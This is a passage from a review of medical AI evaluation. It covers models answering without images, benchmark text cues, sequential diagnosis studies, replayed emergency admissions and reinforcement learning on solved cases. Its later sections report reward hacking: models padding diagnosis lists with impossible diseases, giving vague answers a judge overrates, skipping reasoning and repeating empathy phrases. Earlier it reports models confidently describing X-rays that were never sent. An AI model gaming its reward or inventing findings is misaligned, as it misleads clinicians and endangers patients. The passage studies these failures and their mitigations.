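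Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models while they had the image. They labeled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activity could identify these responses 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is suggestive, but the label is imperfect because a model can give the same answer with and without the image when its guess from the text happens to agree with what the image shows, as Hao and Floresca (2026) point out in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*.

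### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models more fairly. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right, and test all the models with images on the rest. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks:

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
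|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before and after | 1,042 → 240 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,730 → 428 |
| GPT-5.1, with images | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with images | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with images | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. But many of the removed questions may have been good ones. If three models guess at random among five options, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one is right. Ahmed and colleagues made a similar calculation for five models on a larger collection of questions. B-Clean's rule would remove 61% of their multiple-choice questions, compared with 70% if all five models guessed at random. The rule would remove 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

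The method also makes the remaining questions unusually hard, because it keeps those whose text suggests a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is lower than random guessing would give, so the drop does not measure how much of the original score came from text. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

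Wang and colleagues repaired some questions instead of deleting them, and published a set of 1,000. The models they tested scored 5% on it without images, again well below chance, probably because the team had favored questions that seemed to need the image. They call the set "shortcut-mitigated" and do not claim it is free of shortcuts.

Results for somewhat newer models show how much benchmarks differ. Ahmed and colleagues tested five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averaged their accuracy:

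| Benchmark | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 28% | 46% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert questions) | 41% | 43% |

Images more than doubled accuracy on VQA-RAD, where many of the questions tested were open-ended, but hardly improved it on MedXpertQA-MM. These figures are rough because a strict length limit cut off some answers and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions asked without images. The averages exclude empty responses.

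Developers can also check for text cues while writing a benchmark. For *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers laboratory science rather than medicine, experts removed or rewrote questions that could be answered from the text alone. The best of 28 models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%. The questions are also difficult in other ways, so these scores do not measure only the ability to read images.

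### Explanations of images that nobody sent

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 open-ended questions about images they had not attached. The models described the missing image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray that did not exist, describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke on a missing brain scan and named the artery involved. When asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

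When images were missing, Gemini 3 Pro often invented serious diagnoses, including heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Invented diagnoses can also depend on the patient's stated age and race. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports that GPT-5, when asked about chest X-rays, named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients.

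A fluent description of an X-ray is weak evidence that the model has read it. The text-only model trained on ReXVQA wrote explanations, some of which were indistinguishable from those of models given the images. Gu and colleagues found models justifying correct answers with visual features that were not in the image. Asking models to reason step by step did not solve this, and it lowered the accuracy of most models on two benchmarks.

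An explanation can still help a doctor who checks each claim against the image. If a model's explanation includes fluid at the base of the left lung, a radiologist can look there. However plausible the explanation is, a researcher would have to change the image and see whether the description changes with it to show that the model detected the fluid in the image.

Models also need to recognize when an image is too poor to use. Hao and Floresca gradually blurred or added noise to images that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had interpreted correctly and confidently, until its share of confident correct answers was no higher than a model could get by always giving the same answer. At that point, MedGemma still gave an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage, although it was allowed to respond that it did not know.

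Training can reduce the problem. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to answer questions when they had the right image and to decline when the image was blank or belonged to another question. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image as if the image were valid. Afterwards, they did so for 3% to 18%. One model, trained four times, also declined an average of 15% of questions that had the right image, compared with 3% before training. It still answered 24% of questions when it had a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

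## Language models on published cases and replayed admissions

Most medical benchmarks give a model all the information in a single question. A doctor usually starts with a complaint, such as chest pain, and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. To test language models on this process, researchers take a finished case from a medical journal or hospital records and release it piece by piece. The case can still contain traces of how doctors reached the answer.

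### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The journal picks these cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and each ends with a diagnosis. The model being tested starts with a summary of two or three sentences. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only when the tested model asks for it. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the true diagnosis.

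| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft program that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another tries to keep costs down. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

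The physicians' backgrounds and working conditions partly explain their low score. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, all of whom would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the published answers could be found there. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304, but this did not favor the models, which tended to do better on the recent ones. The study therefore shows that o3 beat generalists working alone from memory, but not how it compares with a hospital, where generalists and specialists work together.

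### What published cases have in common

Every case in the journal has a known answer, and rare diseases are far more common there than in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, instead collected 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from the MIMIC-IV database. All of these patients were ill enough to be admitted, but the most common main diagnosis at discharge was just "chest pain".

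The frequency of a disease matters because doctors have to weigh how well it fits the findings against how common it is:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

Suppose a patient's findings are ten times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one (a likelihood ratio of 10), and the common disease affects 1,000 times as many people. The odds of the rare disease are then 1/1,000 × 10, or 1 to 100, a chance of about 1%. If a journal published equal numbers of cases of the two diseases, the odds among its cases with these findings would be 10 to 1, a chance of 91%. A model that named the rare disease for these findings would usually be right about the journal's cases but almost always wrong about patients in a clinic.

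The wording of a case summary can also help a model reach the diagnosis. One summary in the Microsoft study describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and a high hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. Someone who knew the diagnosis wrote up the case, whereas a triage nurse would not know which of a patient's many details to include in such a short summary.

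The gatekeeper removes some of these hints by holding back findings until the model asks for them. But in early trials it answered "Not Available" when a model ordered a test that the published case did not mention, which revealed that the model was on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Still, the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result, so its results may fit the case more neatly than real ones would.

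### Tests for memorization

A model may also have seen the published case and its answer during training. Nori and colleagues checked for this using the 56 most recent cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older cases, which is good evidence that memorization does not explain its results.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. They asked it to list possible diagnoses for 143 cases from the same journal. The list included the correct diagnosis for 79.8% of the cases published before the model's training cutoff and 73.5% of those published afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages imply that the later group had only 34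 cases. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −10 to +23 percentage points, so memorization could have helped considerably.

They also used six cases that researchers have never released, so that nobody can memorize them. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their usual resources. With so few cases, this difference was not quite statistically significant either.

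These checks address only memorization. A recently published case is as new to the model as a newly admitted patient, but its author already knew the diagnosis when writing it.

### Emergency patients at three stages of care

The same paper by Brodeur and colleagues contains the best comparison of a model with physicians on real patients. They randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and used what was in each patient's record at three points: triage by a nurse, evaluation by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internal medicine physicians each read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told their source, and they could rarely tell whether a list came from a physician or the model. A list counted as correct if it included the exact diagnosis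 or something very close.

| Correct lists, out of 76 patients | Triage | Emergency doctor | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 55 (72.4%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| Physician 1 | 42 (55.3%) | 47 (61.8%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Physician 2 | 38 (50.0%) | 40 (52.6%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission. Memorization is very unlikely because the records were private, and nobody had edited them for teaching.

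However, the records contained other clinicians' opinions. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the triage data included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, the second stage added the emergency doctor's reasoning, and the third added the admitting doctors' assessment and plan. A model could therefore score well at admission by repeating what the patient's doctors had already concluded. The two physicians could do the same, so comparing them with o1 is fair, but the comparison does not show that o1 would have found a diagnosis before the treating doctors did. The triage result is the most impressive because the nurse's first impression was the only clinician's opinion the model could draw on.

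The study included only patients whom the hospital admitted, so it cannot show how often o1 would suspect a serious disease in someone well enough to go home. The graders also set the correct diagnosis themselves after reading each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits. This can be a harsh standard for a guess made at triage, because some conditions cannot be identified that early. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built from emergency records, deals with this by checking each diagnosis against the evidence available when the hospital decided to admit the patient.

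In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release saying the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion, and neither o1 nor the two physicians treated anyone. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next.

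Models seem to be worse at judging urgency. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, asked six models to assign an urgency level at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the correct level and 1 is perfect agreement, three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.93, while the best model scored 0.295. All six models did better with completed records, which suggests that tests on finished cases overstate how well they would do at triage. But a language model wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so they may not closely resemble real ones.

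### Letting models choose the tests

Wu and colleagues let the model choose the tests, which the treating doctors had already done in the Boston comparison. The model started with the triage record and the patient's history, then ordered examinations and tests one at a time and received the real results. The histories came from discharge summaries and often included the diagnosis, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each one with only what would have been known when the patient arrived, and they checked the new version for leaked results.

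The test covered 400 visits and ten open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers. It did not include the strongest commercial models, so the results do not show what those can do. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time. The models missed 24% to 45% of the most dangerous conditions, such as heart attacks and tears in the aorta. They often settled on a diagnosis after a single test result. In heart attack cases they got wrong, for example, they typically looked at one troponin result when three were available.

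To see how much the choice of tests mattered, Wu and colleagues also gave each model only the arrival information, and then the complete set of results at once. Every model did better with the complete results. When the models had to choose their own tests, most achieved only 40% to 80% of that improvement. In 45% of the runs where a model chose its own tests and failed, it also failed with all the results, so poor choices were not the only problem.

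Four emergency physicians in China did the same task. On 307 visits they averaged 2.70 points out of 5, compared with 3.41 for Qwen3.8-27B, and they missed 34% of the dangerous conditions, compared with 25%. This is much weaker evidence than the Boston study because the physicians read machine-translated records in an unfamiliar system and each saw different patients. Individual physicians missed between 26% and 50% of the dangerous conditions in their cases.

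If a model ordered a test that the patient's doctors had not performed, it received a note that no result was available. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals what the doctors chose not to order. For example, if there is no scan for a torn aorta, the doctors probably did not suspect a tear. Microsoft's gatekeeper avoids giving this clue by inventing results, but then the model is no longer working only with real data. Some models in the chest pain study kept ordering the same missing test despite the note, until they reached the 20-step limit.

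### An audit of 300 cases in stages

A model can reach the right diagnosis after recommending something dangerous. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT.

For the Chinese admissions, a language model split each record into separate events, each with an exact quotation and the day when the information became available. If the day was uncertain, the researchers used the latest plausible one. The models never saw the doctors' assessments, plans, specialist opinions or discharge orders. An invented admission shows how this works:

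| Stage | What the model sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Symptoms, history, examination | The doctor's plan |
| End of day 1 | Troponin result, heart ultrasound | The cardiologist's opinion |
| End of day 2 | Scan of the heart's arteries, drugs given on day 1 | The decision to send the patient home |
| Final stage | All results | The final diagnosis |

At each stage, the model had to give its working diagnosis and recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. It could see which tests the doctors had run and, a day later, which drugs they had given, so the information it received still revealed some of their thinking.

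An AI judge rated every decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), based on the evidence available at that stage. Three people with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of 300 runs, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. Chen and colleagues used the human ratings to correct the judge's figures. They counted a decision as potentially harmful if it scored at least 2, which means a credible risk of clinically significant harm.

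Among the Chinese hospital runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially harmful decision (95% confidence interval 43% to 67%). The most common failure was to leave out something urgent. The figures for the other two sources were quite different, partly because longer cases give a model more chances to make a mistake:

| Source | Average number of decisions before the final one | Runs with an acceptable diagnosis that included a potentially harmful decision |
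|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases | 1.7 | 39.6% |
| Chinese hospital | 3.8 | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 4.8 | 76.2% |

If each decision had an independent 20% chance of being potentially harmful, a run with four decisions would have a 59% chance of including at least one potentially harmful decision (1 − 0.8⁴). Length is not the whole explanation, because 40.5% of the hospital runs with an acceptable diagnosis already included a potentially harmful decision in the first two stages. The models tested also differed by source, since the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the audit, only on the Chinese hospital's cases.

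GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. About 59% of all its runs therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially harmful decision. These figures are estimates, because physicians rated only some of its runs and the researchers adjusted the judge's ratings of the rest using results from all the models. The audit gives no comparable figure for the patients' own doctors, so it does not show whether the model was safer than they were.

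The 91.6% overstates how well the model can diagnose a patient from scratch. In 79 of the 96 Chinese cases, the admission note contained the diagnosis from the clinic that had referred the patient. This made the task easier, though it is not label leakage, because the hospital's doctors had the same information. The AI judge rated the diagnoses of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, acceptable in 84% of the Chinese cases but only 34% of those from MIMIC-IV, even though the researchers had chosen MIMIC-IV patients with a similar mix of diseases. The referral diagnoses may partly explain the gap, but the records also differed in language and format.

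### Seeing the full record at admission

Chen and colleagues then reran the Chinese cases, giving five models all the test results from the start but still leaving out the doctors' opinions. In the instructions, they told each model which point in the stay it was deciding for.

| AI judge's ratings | Evidence in stages | Full record from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis | 77.4% | 77.8% |
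| Runs with an unacceptable decision on the way | 55.3% | 88.7% |
| Runs with a potentially harmful decision on the way | 80.4% | 89.4% |
| Earlier decisions that named the final diagnosis | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Earlier decisions that were defensible at the time | 69.7% | 41.9% |

The final diagnoses were about equally good, but the earlier decisions were much worse. In 51% of them, the models explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. At admission, Gemma-3-27B ordered fewer urgent tests and more treatments when it had the full record, presumably because it already had the test results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of runs with an unacceptable decision rose from 7% to 66%.

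Part of this increase arose because the judge marked a claim as unsupported if the evidence came later, even though the researchers had given the model that evidence. More importantly, an ordinary benchmark that compared each early diagnosis with the final one would not have detected the problem. The models would have scored 90.9% with the full record and 87.4% without it.

### Correcting a model partway through

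The researchers also tested whether feedback could help a model recover from its first serious error. When told only that its decision had been rejected, the model fixed the error by the next stage in 25% of cases, about the same as with no feedback (24%). When told what the problem was and what to do instead, it fixed the error in 74%. But within two stages, models made a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision in 30% of the cases with an explanation, compared with 20% after a simple rejection. This may be because the models kept following the correction after new results had made it outdated.

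### Disagreement about harm and tests that nobody ordered

The harm figures depend heavily on who does the rating. In a pilot study, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether a decision was potentially harmful was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge rated 50% of all decisions potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard. All the raters knew the patient's final diagnosis. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but knowing the outcome may have made some early decisions look worse than they were.

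The 55.2% is therefore a rough estimate under one standard. This problem affects the comparison between staged and full records less, because the same judge rated both, but the comparison still depends entirely on that judge.

Replaying a record also cannot show what would have happened if the doctors had acted differently. A test they never performed has no result, so a model that recommends a useful extra test gets no new information from it at the next stage. The final diagnosis, like other labels taken from records, leaves out whatever the doctors missed. If they missed a blood clot in the lung because nobody ordered a scan, the raters would probably mark down a model that suspected one.

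## Reward hacking in language models trained on solved cases

Developers can also use closed cases to train a language model with reinforcement learning. They give the model the opening description of a case, have it propose diagnoses, and reward it when one of them matches the recorded answer. A program can often check a mathematical answer exactly, but diagnoses are harder to compare because a disease can have more than one name and some names cover several diseases. Developers therefore usually use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether the proposed and recorded diagnoses match. The first model can raise its score either by getting better at diagnosis or by giving answers that the judge overrates.

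In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to the same case and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If four answers score 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0, the average is 0.225, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first. The whole answer becomes more likely, including any parts that did nothing to earn the score.

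Researchers applied reinforcement learning to medical records before they used it with language models. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that recommended doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. It learned from intensive care records, with a reward when a patient survived for 90 days. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues explained in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) why such comparisons are weak evidence. Doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for their choices, and few patients in old records received the treatment a new program would have chosen. If each of a doctor's decisions independently had a 50% chance of matching the program's, only one patient in 1,024 would have received the recommended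 treatment ten times in a row. Training on diagnoses avoids part of this problem, because the recorded answer stays the same whatever the model proposes.

### A reward for ranked lists of diseases

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases from a Chinese teaching website and a Chinese medical journal. The model first reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope. It then lists up to ten possible diseases, from most to least likely, and requests further tests. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

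The judge was a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers tried a smaller judge with 7 billion parameters, but it made serious counting errors and wrong judgments.

If the correct disease is in place i on a list of n diseases, the model earns

score = e^(−i/τ) ÷ (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

and it earns 0 if the disease is missing. The setting τ determines how quickly the score falls from one place to the next. The researchers used 0.8 for cases with only the initial information and 1.5 for cases with test results. The formula gives these scores:

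| Place of the correct disease | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only disease listed | 1 | 1 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Second of three | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| First of ten | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Tenth of ten | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The scores for the places on a list always add up to 1. If p₁ is the probability that the first disease is the recorded answer, p₂ the probability for the second, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the scores for each place, then

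expected score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is a weighted average of the diseases' probabilities. Adding a disease at the end raises the average only if the new disease is more probable than the current average.

Suppose a model lists three diseases with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%. With τ at 0.8, the expected score is 0.413. Adding a fourth disease with a probability of 2% lowers it to 0.407, while listing only the first disease raises it to 0.50. The best strategy under this formula is therefore to name a single disease, although the researchers wanted a broad list at the first stage.

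An all-or-nothing reward, which pays 1 if the correct disease appears anywhere on the list, has the opposite effect. The three diseases earn 0.80 on average, the fourth raises this to 0.82, and every further possibility can only help. Hua and colleagues compared such a reward with three versions of their formula:

| Reward | Correct disease on first list | Correct final diagnosis | Average length of first list |
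|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.7 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.3 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.4 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the lists nearly reached the limit of ten diseases. The formula shortened them, but they still contained far more than one disease, possibly because the instructions ask for all plausible diseases. The model also earned a bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that could distinguish between the diseases on its list, and a list of one disease may not qualify.

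### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

Hua and colleagues report two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the model added rare diseases to every list, including some that the patient could not have, such as one that occurs only in the opposite sex. They attribute this to training cases with unusual answers, where listing rare diseases earned points.

This explanation fits an all-or-nothing reward, but it is doubtful for the ranked formula. A disease that is the answer in 10 of the 959 cases has about a 1% chance of being correct if the model adds it without regard to the patient. Adding it would raise the expected reward only if the other diseases on the list had an average probability below 1%. The average would be much higher for a model that often put the correct disease near the top. If a list is already ordered from most to least likely, adding an even less likely disease can never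 raise the expected reward.

However, the formula does little to discourage the habit. With τ at 0.8, adding an impossible fourth disease lowers the expected score by less than 2%, and adding a tenth barely lowers it. The habit could therefore have persisted without increasing the reward. It could also have started under a different reward, or the judge may have accepted some rare diseases by mistake. Hua and colleagues do not say which reward they were using when they noticed the habit.

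The second hack was to give vague diagnoses, which the judge accepted as matches for many different diseases. The paper's explanation for this hack agrees with the arithmetic. Suppose a specific tumor has a 30% chance of being the recorded answer, but the judge would accept "soft tissue tumor" in 70% of cases. The vague answer raises the expected score from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever the value of τ. The model scores higher in training without getting better at diagnosis, and its answer is less useful to a doctor choosing a treatment.

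### Penalties for both hacks

To stop this, the researchers had the judge check for diseases that clearly contradict the recorded diagnosis or do not exist. If it finds one, the list scores −0.3, even if it includes the correct disease. With τ at 0.8, a list of ten with the correct disease first would otherwise score 0.71, so the penalty is a strong deterrent when the judge detects the problem.

The judge may often miss an impossible diagnosis because its instructions include the recorded diagnosis and the model's list, but not the description of the patient. If the recorded diagnosis is ovarian cancer, the judge can rule out testicular cancer. But if a woman has lung cancer, nothing in those instructions reveals her sex, so the judge has no basis for ruling out testicular cancer.

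To catch vague answers, the judge also receives the other diseases doctors considered in the original case. A diagnosis that fits most of them is too broad and triggers the same penalty. For example, if the doctors considered three tumors of the blood vessels, "vascular tumor" would fit them all. The check is sensible, but only 384 of the 959 cases (40%) had such a list.

A penalty discourages vague answers only if it is both large enough and likely enough. If a vague answer scores 0.7 when the judge accepts it and −0.3 when the judge catches it, while an honest answer scores 0.3 on average, the vague answer has a higher average reward unless the judge catches it at least 40% of the time.

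The published examples suggest that the penalties did not fully work. In one, a 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid, and the recorded diagnosis was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer caused by a herpesvirus. The trained model's first list of ten diagnoses did not include it, but eight entries were kinds of "metastatic" tumor, meaning one that has spread from elsewhere in the body. These included "metastatic tumor" itself and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign lump of fat that does not spread. One example cannot show how common such lists are, and Hua and colleagues do not report the rate of hacking with or without the penalties.

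### Different judges for the final test

A model trained against one judge may learn that judge's mistakes. Hua and colleagues therefore used three other models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-5, as judges for the final test on 110 English and 276 Chinese cases. A human expert also checked 50 cases.

The trained model had the correct disease on its first list in 64.8% of cases, averaged over the three judges. This was slightly more than any other model tested, some of them much larger. Its final diagnosis was correct in 38.2% of cases, well below the 48.2% for the larger QwQ-32B. Another version of the same small model, trained to imitate worked examples, scored 49.6% and 30.1% with the AI judges. The human expert's figures for the trained model were similar to the judges' averages, at 68% and 34%. The gains were therefore probably not just a quirk of the training judge.

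The judges still disagreed on the English cases, where Qwen2.5-Max accepted 68.8% of the trained model's first lists and GPT-5 accepted only 56.4%. This gap of 12.4 percentage points was the largest for any model in the comparison, as expected if training had adapted the model to a judge from the Qwen family. But the gap is only about 14 cases, and another model had a larger gap on the Chinese cases.

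Changing the judge also does not fix weaknesses that all judges share. In the final test, the judge had to decide whether the true diagnosis "or a close approximation" was on the list. The instructions did not include the penalties for vague and contradictory answers, so a model could still have gained from being vague. Long lists also had an advantage at the first stage, because the correct disease counted wherever it appeared.

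### A simulator that knows the diagnosis

When the model requests a test, a simulator supplies the result. The simulator first looks for a real result in the case report, but only 287 of the training cases contain any. If there is none, it consults a database that links 1,629 diseases to 465 laboratory markers. If neither source can supply a result, another language model, which receives the patient's true diagnosis, makes up a plausible one.

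A simulator that answers vague test requests can reveal the diagnosis. In the case of a woman with an eyelid growth, the trained model asked for "FISH, PCR, etc.", two methods of detecting genetic material, without saying what to look for. The simulator replied that both were positive for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. The model then gave the correct diagnosis, although the disease had not been among its original ten diagnoses. A real laboratory would have needed to know which virus or gene to test for.

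A simulator can also reveal too much by making results too typical. Suppose a marker is positive in 80% of patients with disease A and 20% of patients with disease B, and both diseases are equally likely. In real patients, a positive result raises the chance of A from 50% to 80%. If the simulator always returns the typical result for the true disease, a positive result always means A.

Hua and colleagues tested whether the simulated results were plausible and rated 84.8% of them correct. But under the rating instructions, a result counts as correct if it is reasonable given the true diagnosis, so a simulator that always revealed the disease could get a perfect score.

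In a more informative experiment, the researchers gave the models as much of the real case information as possible, including later results, and asked for a diagnosis in one step. Five of the eight models did better when they instead requested tests and received the simulator's answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning, for example, scored 32.9% in one step and 38.2% when requesting tests. The researchers take this as evidence that seeking information in stages helps, but leaks from the simulator or missing information in the original reports could produce the same pattern. The simulator cannot have given the answer away completely, since most final diagnoses were still wrong.

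Microsoft's gatekeeper had a similar weakness, but it was built to test models. The risk is greater if developers train models with such a simulator, as Hua and colleagues suggest for future work, because a model could learn that a vague request brings a revealing answer. Developers could check a simulator for this weakness by giving it the same vague request twice, with a different true diagnosis each time, and seeing whether the replies name different viruses or genes.

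### Answers without reasoning

Models can also learn to skip parts of the task that the reward does not measure. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) studied this problem on multiple-choice medical questions. The instructions told the model to reason in one marked section and answer in another. When asked how to treat a patient's itchy eyes, the model only named the correct eye drops in the reasoning section, then gave the letter of its answer. In other cases it put its reasoning outside the marked section.

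The researchers subtracted two penalties from the reward for a correct answer:

total reward = w_b × correctness − w_a × early answer − w_s × misplaced text

The three weights w set how much each part counts. A program detects early answers by comparing the reasoning section with phrases such as "the correct answer is" and applies a penalty if their meanings are too similar. The penalty for misplaced text applies when the model writes too many words before the reasoning section.

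Bin Tarek and Beheshti report less reward hacking and good accuracy, but their checks measure the form of the answer. A model could avoid the first penalty by adding irrelevant medical sentences before its conclusion, and genuine reasoning that ends with one of the listed phrases might trigger the penalty. Even well-presented reasoning would be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, as with the explanations of missing X-rays.

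### Repeated empathy

In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to interview a simulated patient and reach a diagnosis. A judge rated each turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, information gathering and empathy. Early in training, the model began repeating sympathetic statements that raised its empathy score but gave the patient little information. The researchers noticed this because they read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day.

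They adjusted the weights and added a veto. A negative rating for safety sets the reward for that turn to −1, and a negative rating for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. Otherwise, the reward is

Σ wᵢSᵢ ÷ (5 × Σ wᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the rating for each quality and wᵢ its weight. Empathy has a weight of 0.5 out of a total of 6.2. A reply with a perfect 5 for empathy and 0 for everything else therefore earns only 0.08. Repeating sympathetic phrases can still pay a little, but much less than improving the other qualities.

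Lai and colleagues report that later reviews found the measures effective, but they give no rate. When they tested the veto separately, 1.8% of replies had a negative safety rating without it and 0.8% with it. If each of the 500 test cases counts once, that is nine replies compared with four. The ratings came from the researchers' own judge, which the model had been trained to satisfy.

That judge was not very reliable. On 40 cases, the correlation between its rankings and those of two physicians was only about 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In one published example, a patient refused a scan because of privacy concerns and asked for alternatives. The model's reply asked about kidney function and other symptoms but didn't mention alternatives, yet it earned a high reward of 0.719 out of 1.

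### Diagnosis without a work-up

A reward for the final diagnosis alone gives a model no reason to order tests if it can guess the disease from the opening description. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, designed a reward to prevent this in published cases of rare diseases. If d is the credit for a correct diagnosis and c is the share of the available image reports that the model obtained, then

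reward = d × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

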